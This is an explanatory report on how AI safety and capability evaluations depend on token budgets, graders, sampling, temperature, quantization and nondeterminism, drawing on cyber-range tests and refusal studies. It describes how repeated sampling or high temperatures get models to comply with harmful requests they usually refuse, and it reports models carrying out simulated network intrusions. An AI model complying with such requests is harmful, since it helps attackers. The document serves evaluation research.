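The researchers also say "overthinking" explains 1,193 cases in which a model finished its reply under two token limits but was right under the lower limit and wrong under the higher one. Their design doesn't support that conclusion. The limit isn't part of the model's input, so at temperature zero, a reply that finishes within 512 tokens should be the same when the limit is 4,096. The changed answers are more likely to come from small numerical differences between runs or from a change of provider. Llama-3.1 8B, which the researchers ran through three providers, accounts for 712 of the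 cases. Models with a single provider had some too, so switching providers can't be the whole explanation.

### Graders that run out of tokens

Many graders are now reasoning models with their own response limits. Taşaltı and colleagues studied a metric that counts a correct maths solution only if a judge model also approves the reasoning. The gap between the ordinary score and the judged score should measure how often models reach right answers through bad reasoning.

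One judge, a Gemma-4 model limited to 16,384 tokens, hit that limit on 33–54% of its judgments of Qwen3.5's solutions to competition problems. To pass, a solution needed more approvals than rejections across three judgments. A judgment cut off at the limit counted as neither, so a solution could fail without a single rejection.

The gap was 5.7 points with this judge and 1.4 with another judge on the same solutions. When the researchers counted every judgment cut off by the token limit as an approval, 92.7% of the 5.7-point gap disappeared. That percentage is an upper bound on the limit's effect, since some of those judgments would have ended in rejection, but it is high enough that the gap may provide almost no evidence about the reasoning.

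The same thing could happen in a harm test that counts a reply as harmful only if the judge labels it harmful. Long, detailed replies take the most tokens to judge and may also be the most dangerous. If the judge ran out of tokens on these replies, the tested model would look safer, even if it had finished every reply.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about token limits concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet four kinds of puzzle, each in a range of sizes. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, and they took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

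One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move in a response of at most 64,000 tokens.

In a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models were failing because the lists were too long. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a list cannot fit within a limit of L tokens if

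10 · (2^N − 1) + C > L

where C is the number of tokens for everything else in the reply. Even with C at zero, a limit of 64,000 allows at most 6,400 moves:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

A model is therefore certain to fail at 13 or more disks, however well it reasons. It is also certain to fail at 12 if it writes out the full list in both its reasoning and its answer. The prompt asked for complete lists during the reasoning, but models tended to skip them for large puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

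But the collapse began at seven or eight disks, where the list takes up a few percent of the limit. Lawsen seemed to explain this in an early version of the reply by assuming that models write out the whole list again after each move, which would use up the limit at about seven disks. After commenters pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen corrected the estimate and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit.

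The position of the errors is also evidence against truncation as the cause. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, only about 400 tokens into the list. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a later test with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No reply hit the limit, and the researchers concluded that token limits were not the main obstacle. Random sampling doesn't seem to be the cause either. At temperature zero, DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than with sampling.

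Lawsen's remaining explanation is that models cut long lists short by choice. In one replication, a model described the pattern and then stopped "to avoid making this too long". A grader would mark that as a failure even though the model had room to continue and may have been able to. This could explain lists that are correct but incomplete, but not lists with a wrong move near the beginning. Finding out how much it explains would require counting how many of the failed lists broke a rule and how many only stopped early.

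Lawsen was right about a different fault, unrelated to tokens. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, and the original paper had marked models wrong for failing to find one. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The main result for this puzzle still holds, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves to solve.

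Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a firm figure. Writing out the moves would have taken about 328,000 tokens. The program is a textbook exercise, so the result doesn't show that the models could carry out the steps themselves. Shojaee and colleagues found that putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help models carry them out. They ruled out tools because they wanted to measure step-by-step reasoning. An evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities would have to allow tools, because a person who wanted the solution would run the program.

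## UK cyber tests repeated with larger token budgets

The task budget is the limit that matters most for agents. In the 2025 joint exercise, doubling it barely helped Model E, a typical result for models at the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that most models stopped improving long before they had used all their available tokens.

UK AISI and the security company Irregular gave older and newer frontier models much larger budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. All the models did better, and those released since about November 2025 gained more than the older ones. At AISI, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

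That 8% is about six tasks, if the suite had the 71 tasks that a later AISI paper lists. Luck could account for some of them, because a model that solves a task in one run out of ten on a small budget will still fail five runs in a row 59% of the time. UK AISI says its samples are large enough to show the overall effect but too small to give precise success rates.

### Twelve models and seven benchmarks

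In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues then checked whether the pattern held outside hacking. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks of software engineering, maths, medicine and expert knowledge, and added AISI's existing results on two hacking benchmarks. The combined results cover 12 models, although no single benchmark covers more than ten.

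One of the hacking benchmarks is a suite of 71 short capture-the-flag tasks. The other, The Last Ones, is a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). The agent must complete 32 steps to steal data from a company's protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Each model attempted every task five times, except on the main benchmarks, where it made five attempts under each of two feedback conditions. The budgets were 5 to 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks, 50 million on the short hacking tasks and 100 million on the range. These budgets include both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. An agent rereads its earlier work at every turn, so it can use a million tokens while writing far fewer.

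Two other features of the setup let the models use such budgets. When the context in a main-benchmark run passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarized the earlier turns and the summary replaced them, a technique called context compaction. The model could also submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other it only got the message "Your answer has been saved". A run ended early if another model judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent.

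The researchers plotted the average score against the number of tokens, much as in the joint exercise, but they counted a run's tokens only up to the point where it first reached its best score. The curve can therefore never fall, because an agent that finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one is still scored on the right one.

### What the extra tokens bought

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their own token limit with the score at the largest budget that published tests usually allow. The last column below divides the gain in score by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which puts the benchmarks on a common scale.

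| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
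| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because its usual budget was already close to the tested limit. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the test had just 12 problems, each worth 8.3 percentage points.

On the short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. This was a low bar, since a model counted as still improving if the last doubling of the budget added at least 0.3 points. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 because it was stuck and Mythos Preview, a much stronger Anthropic model, after completing most of the steps. No model finished the range on less than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026).

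HealthBench was the exception, with all six models reaching their plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. That can't be the full explanation, because the models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam either, and their scores there rose by 11.9 points. McFadyen and colleagues also mention the scaffold and the grader as possible causes of the plateau.

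### Time horizons at two budgets

AISI summarises its hacking results as an 80% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert would need) that a model completes 80% of the time. Increasing the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the estimate for the current frontier from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

In February 2026 AISI had used the smaller budget to estimate that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from 2 hours to 14 would take about 13 months, so changing the token budget moved the estimate about as much as a year of progress would. Lyptus Research, an independent group, found a similar effect. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the group raised the budget from 2 to 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*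 (2026).

The budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a trend with a doubling time of 4.7 months became 60% steeper, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months. (This is only an illustration, because the 4.7 months come from a longer period.)

The direction of these changes is more certain than their size. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), published two months earlier, reports that the longest task in the suite was 12 hours and that only six tasks were eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is longer than any task it tested. AISI's penalised logistic fit gives a finite estimate even when a model solves almost every task, but that estimate then depends partly on the penalty.

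### Why a cap removes the longest tasks first

AISI looked for the cheapest successful run on each of 289 software and hacking tasks. The tokens needed rose with the time a human would take, roughly as a power law:

tokens = k · h^α

where h is the human time, k is a constant and α is between about 0.7 and 1.0. With a budget of B tokens, an agent can therefore finish tasks no longer than

h = (B / k)^(1/α)

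The agent gets a full attempt at short tasks because they fit within the budget. On long tasks it runs out of tokens, and the evaluator records a failure that may not reflect a lack of ability.

A cap can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose last year's best model could finish half-hour tasks and this year's can finish eight-hour tasks. That is a 16-fold increase, or one doubling every three months. If a cap stops every run on tasks longer than two hours, the old model's horizon stays at half an hour, because it would have failed the longer tasks anyway, but the new model's drops to two hours. Progress then appears to have taken six months per doubling.

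According to the formula, a budget 20 times larger allows tasks 20 to 72 times longer. The frontier's horizon rose only sevenfold, so something besides the budget must still be limiting the models. But AISI also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, which seem to imply an exponent of about 1.7. A 20-fold budget would then allow tasks only six times longer, and the larger budget alone could explain nearly the whole rise. AISI said the full analysis was forthcoming.

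A task's length is also only a rough guide to whether a token cap will stop a model from solving it. With the 2.5-million-token cap in place, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

It is less clear whether newer models also gain more from each additional token. McFadyen and colleagues found that they did on the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but saw little or no trend on the other three benchmarks they compared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. Even if the gain per token doesn't rise, growth in the useful budget makes a fixed cap increasingly misleading.

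### Reasons to keep a cap

AISI kept its cap of 2.5 million tokens for its published trend, though it says this understates what models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. The cap also keeps new results comparable with old ones.

The comparability argument is good when the question is which models are about equally capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) matched open-weight models with older closed models on 70 tasks at 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The matches stayed the same with 50 million tokens and the full suite of 96 tasks.

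Using a token cap to make horizons measurable is harder to defend. It makes easy tasks hard by limiting tokens, so the result partly measures how efficiently a model uses them. Harder tasks are the better remedy, and AISI has been building them. On 1 December 2026, it published results from a cyber range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results clearly separate the two generations, but the range is already too easy to show which Astra model is more capable.

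Cost is a relatively weak reason for a government institute to use small token budgets. With a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI paid an average of about $10 per run, and always less than $60. At the average price, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. The total rises quickly for evaluators who test many models or need many repeats.

A token cap is also an imperfect way to hold cost equal. At list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could afford one run with Opus or about 70 with DeepSeek.

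### Does feedback change what the test measures?

A sceptic could object that these curves don't measure capability, because an agent that can submit hundreds of answers and is told each time whether it was right can keep guessing. Few users already know the answer, so few could give an agent this feedback.

Comparing results with and without feedback partly tests whether feedback explains the gains from a larger budget. On FrontierMath, the larger budget added 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without, so feedback explains almost none of the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, so feedback explains nearly half of the gain, even though the researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent guessing.

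Even in the runs without feedback, the scoring was generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then moved away from it, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers.

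All the runs on the hacking benchmarks had feedback, so the study can't show how much feedback contributed to those results, which matter most for safety. But feedback is more realistic in hacking than in an exam, since an attacker can usually tell whether a password works or a file has arrived. Unlimited failed attempts are less realistic. AISI's ranges, at least through July 2026, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

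Evaluators also have to decide whether to spend the budget on one long run or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the effect of splitting each benchmark's budget among ten independent runs and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. The average success rate rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. For three of the newest models, splitting the budget lowered the FrontierMath score.

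Taking the best of ten runs raised the HealthBench score from 50.1% to 78.4%, which would mean that its plateau applies only to single long runs. However, the grading model made large errors. The researchers argue that these errors would cancel out because they raised scores about as often as they lowered them. They would cancel out in an average, but picking the best of ten favours runs that the grader overrated, so part of the 28-point gain may be noise.

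*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that after the first few compactions, a coding agent's long run improved no faster than repeated independent attempts. On one packing problem with a total of 100 million tokens, three sessions did better than either one long session or ten short ones. Results from single runs can therefore level off even when dividing the same tokens among several runs would do better.

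### Choosing what to report

A full curve shows the score at every budget, but people who set safety thresholds often want one number. METR (2026) compared the ways of getting one from a curve, including these:

| Measure | When it works | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score at a fixed budget | Extra spending makes little difference | Scores are still rising at that budget |
| Score at the plateau | The curve flattens at an affordable budget | The curve never flattens |
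| Cost of reaching a fixed score | All the models can reach that score | A model can't reach it at any price |
| Expenditure horizon | People overtake the agent at some budget | The agent does better at every budget |

The expenditure horizon is the largest sum at which an agent does at least as well as a person who spends the same amount.

For a dangerous capability, the score at the plateau is closest to what an evaluator needs because it doesn't require guessing how patient an attacker is. AISI is developing a practical version, the "minimum informative budget", which it finds by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as the token budget grows. If scores don't plateau, the evaluator needs the curve up to the most a plausible attacker could spend. The low end of the curve is also useful because it shows what people with little money could achieve.

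Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It should fall at first as the token budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants many successes for little money, but it can be far too low to show what a model can do. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every attempt used its whole budget, a success would take 40 million tokens at the lower limit and 167 million at the higher one, but a model held to the lower limit would fail any task that takes more than 2 million tokens to solve.

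A model that runs up a large token bill may be doing a large task rather than succeeding by brute force. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) separates two reasons why costs rise. Models may be doing bigger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may be spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same job. Redwood uses "inference scaling" only for the second, and suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from models doing bigger jobs, though the paper's charts use invented data.

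By this standard, The Last Ones is mostly a big job. If an expert charged $100 an hour, 20 hours of work would cost $2,000, and a run of 100 million tokens at Opus 4.6's prices costs about 4% of that. At those prices, a model that succeeded in three runs out of ten, as GPT-5.5 did, would cost less than $300 per success. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would stop the same run after about $2 of token use.

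## Refusals that change from one sample to the next

UK AISI ran every hacking task at least five times, but refusal tests usually send each harmful request only once. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how reliable a single reply is.

Larsen sent 876 direct requests for harmful content, drawn from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 replies. (A seed is the number that starts the software's random draws.) Larsen used no system prompt and no top-p or top-k trimming, and limited replies to 512 tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The figures here come from the latest version of Larsen's paper.

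A request "flips" if its replies don't all get the same label. Across all 20 replies, 24.9% of requests flipped on average, from 18.3% for Gemma 3 12B to 27.8% for Qwen3 8B. With the temperature fixed and only the seed changing, the share that flipped was:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
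| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Many of these flips are between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the overall flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. So for about one request in nine, a model fully complied in some replies and not in others. Requests for copyrighted text, which are among the less dangerous, were the least stable.

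The Qwen3 8B figures may also be unreliable because the model reasons before answering by default, and Larsen reports using the default chat template. If reasoning was on, a 512-token limit would have cut off many replies before the answer, as it did on maths questions, and Claude would have been labelling unfinished reasoning.

Larsen also measured how often a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B got the same label as the majority of its replies to the same request, this time with Llama 3.1 70B as the grader. Across all temperatures, agreement was 92.5%. When the temperature was fixed, agreement fell from 98.7% at zero to 90.3% at 1.0. With three replies instead of one at 1.0, it was 94.8%. Larsen recommends at least three replies per request, and ten or more before a decision to deploy a model.

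These agreement figures are a little too high, because the single reply is one of the replies that decide the majority. If a model refuses a request half the time, one reply matches the majority of its own group of five 69% of the time, but matches a fresh reply only 50% of the time. A more serious objection is that the majority label is the wrong standard for a test meant to detect harm.

### Average rate, majority vote and any-of-ten

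Suppose a model always refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and answers each of the other 20 with probability 0.1 per try. An evaluator who sends every request once should expect 20 × 0.1 = 2 compliant replies, or 2%.

An evaluator might send every request ten times and count it as answered if any reply complies. Each of the 20 requests then has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of at least one compliant reply, so the expected result is 13%. If the evaluator takes a majority vote instead, a request counts as answered only if at least six of the ten replies comply. The chance of that is about 1 in 7,000 for each request, so the result is almost always 0%.

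| Rule | Expected result | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reply per request | 2% | How many replies comply if people ask once? |
| Any of ten replies | 13% | How many requests can someone get answered within ten tries? |
| Majority of ten replies | 0% | How many requests does the model usually answer? |

In this example, a single reply matches the majority label 98% of the time, so one reply per request is nearly enough by Larsen's measure. But the majority vote hides all 20 requests that the model sometimes answers.

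In general, if pᵢ is the probability that the model complies with request i, then for n requests and k tries

average rate = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ

any-of-k rate = (1/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The average doesn't determine the any-of-k rate. In a set of 100 requests, a 2% average could mean that the model always answers two requests and never answers the rest, which gives an any-of-ten rate of 2%. It could also mean that the model answers each request 2% of the time, which gives about 18%. The evaluator has to repeat the same requests to tell these cases apart.

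*V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, estimates the rate for smaller numbers of tries from runs that the evaluator already has. If an agent failed in c of N runs on a task, the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, include a failure is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One failure in four runs gives 25% for one try, 50% for two and 75% for three. The benchmark's documentation warns that four safe runs don't prove that an agent is always safe. An agent that fails a tenth of the time will get through four runs without a failure 66% of the time.

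The choice of rule makes a large difference in real tests. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that DrugAgent, a drug-research agent, complied with harmful requests in 50.0% of replies, while at least one of three replies complied for 72% of requests. If each reply to every request had a 50% chance of complying, the any-of-three rate would have been 87.5%, so the agent must have answered some requests reliably and refused others reliably. For the base model without the agent software, the two figures were 1.3% and 2%.

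An attacker may not need much persistence. In Larsen's data, at least one of 20 replies complied in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, and in half of those the expected number of tries to get an answer was two or fewer. The count of 454 leaves out most of the rare failures, because a model that answers a request 1% of the time will refuse all 20 times in 82% of such tests.

### Repeated samples and grader errors

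Repeating requests also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8. According to a keyword search, every request succeeded at least once. The share of requests that succeeded at least once was 80% and 50% according to two other automatic graders, and about 42% according to manual inspection. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe replies, so the share of requests that succeed at least once in 100 tries is unreliable until someone has read the replies counted as successes.

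Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted a jailbreak as successful only if a judge model classified it as harmful ten times out of ten. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from the judge's randomness.

They conclude that single verdicts inflate success rates. But requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten deflates them, because a judge with a random 5% chance of missing a harmful reply on each verdict would reject 40% of harmful replies. A majority vote works better. The judge's verdicts all concern the same text, so disagreement among them is error, whereas variation among a model's replies is part of the behavior that the evaluator wants to measure.

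### Refusals at high temperatures

In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that changing generation settings such as temperature was sometimes enough to make open models answer requests they normally refused. Later results vary by model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made every Llama-based model tested more harmful on average but had no clear effect on Mistral-based ones. In the joint agent tests, higher temperatures also worsened results for only one of two models. Monteuuis and colleagues saw attack success change by up to 18 points between temperatures of 0 and 1, in no consistent direction.

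*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su et al., 2026) tested seven open models at temperatures up to 2.0. Each model received 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, first at temperature zero and then ten times at each higher temperature. At 2.0, the models repeated 91.9% of the refusals they had given at zero. But 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts refused at zero, depending on the model, got at least one coherent non-refusal in the ten replies.

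If every refusal had the same 8.1% chance of failing on each try, 57% would have failed at least once in ten tries, so the failures were concentrated on a minority of prompts. Howard and colleagues selected prompts that the model had refused at temperature zero, so the 8.1% counts refusals that disappeared but no new ones, and doesn't measure the fall in the overall refusal rate. Some of those prompts were harmless, and a reply that doesn't refuse may still contain nothing dangerous.

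Much of the effect seems to come from the first few words of the reply. At temperature zero, 87 of Qwen2.5 7B's 91 refusals on one set of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2.0, 43% of its replies to prompts it had refused differed from the original opening within the first four tokens. About half of those replies no longer opened in any known way of starting a refusal.

To avoid losing refusals, Howard and colleagues use software that first generates the beginning of a reply at temperature zero. If the beginning looks like a refusal, the software finishes the reply and returns it. Otherwise it discards the text and samples a new reply at the requested temperature. This preserved 98.3% of refusals and typically added 2–4% to the response time for other prompts. If a provider adopted this software, an evaluator could wrongly attribute the consistent refusals to the model's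 weights.

### Quantization and temperature together

Companies often quantize a model and raise its temperature in the same product. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision and at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They collected about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations and graded them with a panel of six models.

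For seven of the nine models, the 4-bit version complied with harmful requests no more often than the 16-bit original. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature mostly affected consistency. At a temperature of 1.0, the rate of flipped decisions reached 53.0% among the vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature together usually did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

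A refusal rate can stay the same even when many individual decisions change. If ten refused requests become answered and ten answered requests become refused, 20 labels have changed but they cancel out in the average. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* measured this with 8-bit copies of three small models at temperature zero. Quantization changed the label on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, but no harm rate moved by more than 1.2 points, and none of those shifts was statistically significant. A changed label on one request is therefore no evidence that quantization made a model less safe, so the evaluator has to compare rates on the same set of requests.

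The same study did find shifts in 4-bit copies of two models, in opposite directions. When Qwen2.5-3B was forced to begin its replies with eight tokens of a compliant answer, the 4-bit copy went on to harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% for the original. On jailbreaks without a forced opening, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8%, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, but about as many plainly worded ones as before, so it seems to be reacting more to the style of a request rather than recognising harm better. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift.

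To test whether any errors of that size would cause the same shift, the researcher added random errors of the same size to the original weights. Their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors tended to reverse the shift, and doubling them made it larger. The shift therefore depends on the particular rounding errors in each build, so two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently.

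That may be why audits of quantized models disagree. Prasad and Pal used a single 4-bit method, AWQ, which reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's in the study of rounding errors. The same study describes an earlier audit, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), in which some formats changed refusal by up to 57 points while another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed it by more than 3. Prasad and Pal's result gives reason to expect little harm from 4-bit copies of well-aligned models, but it can't replace a test of the copy that people will use.

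### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same text

A seed should make no difference at temperature zero, yet 5–12% of requests in Larsen's study flipped at that setting.

The grader, Claude, caused some of those flips because it ran at its default temperature of 1.0. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, yet Claude labeled the replies inconsistently for nine of those requests. If Claude was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would account for about 51 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical replies to each of 643 requests, and Claude was inconsistent on only one, so Claude probably explains few of Llama's flips.

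The wording of the replies also differed. Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical replies across all five seeds for only 17.6% of requests, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 73.4%.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces such differences to rounding. Computers round to a limited number of digits after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

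The logits for a request depend slightly on how busy the server is, because the number of requests in the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. When the two most likely tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different word. A common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab shows that this isn't the main cause, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result.

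To see how often this happens, the lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the software's routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

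The fix makes inference slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the new routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving engine SGLang adopted the approach, which makes it available to evaluators who run open-weight models themselves.

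Customers of commercial endpoints usually have no such choice. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five models through APIs ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have made them deterministic. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs. They also report a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance, which combine results from all ten runs and don't correspond to actual runs. The best case counts a question as correct if any run got it right, and the worst case counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong.

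Their 2024 preprint, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gives results for each model, all of them now old. On college maths, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for half of the questions and never wrote the same text ten times. When the researchers ran Llama-3 8B on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic, which fits the lab's explanation. (Differences between companies' serving software can add to the variation.)

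Clear refusals should mostly survive these small differences, because a model usually commits to refusing within a few tokens. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) supports this for one group of tests with Llama-3.2 3B, in which changing the number format altered 36–53% of the texts but left the safety rates the same. Refusals are probably less stable for borderline requests, and for models that write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before they decide.

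### How many replies are enough

The number of replies an evaluator needs depends on whether the aim is to detect a behavior or to estimate its rate. If a model shows a behavior with probability p on each independent try, the number of tries k that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3/p when p is small.

| Probability per try | Chance of seeing it in 3 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
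| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 27% | 29 |
| 1% | 3% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,995 |

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) warns that sampling three or fewer replies per prompt underestimates the risk of failure. Sampling so few replies does undercount the prompts that ever fail, but it makes the estimate of the average failure rate noisier without biasing it.

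Estimating how often a model answers a request takes more replies than detecting that it sometimes does. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/k), where p is the rate and k is the number of replies, so for a request that the model answers 10% of the time, a margin of five points requires 139 replies. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates settle after about 20 to 50 replies per prompt. At 50 replies, the margin for that request would still be eight points. Fifty replies are enough to find requests that fail often, but they would miss a behavior with a 1% rate 61% of the time.

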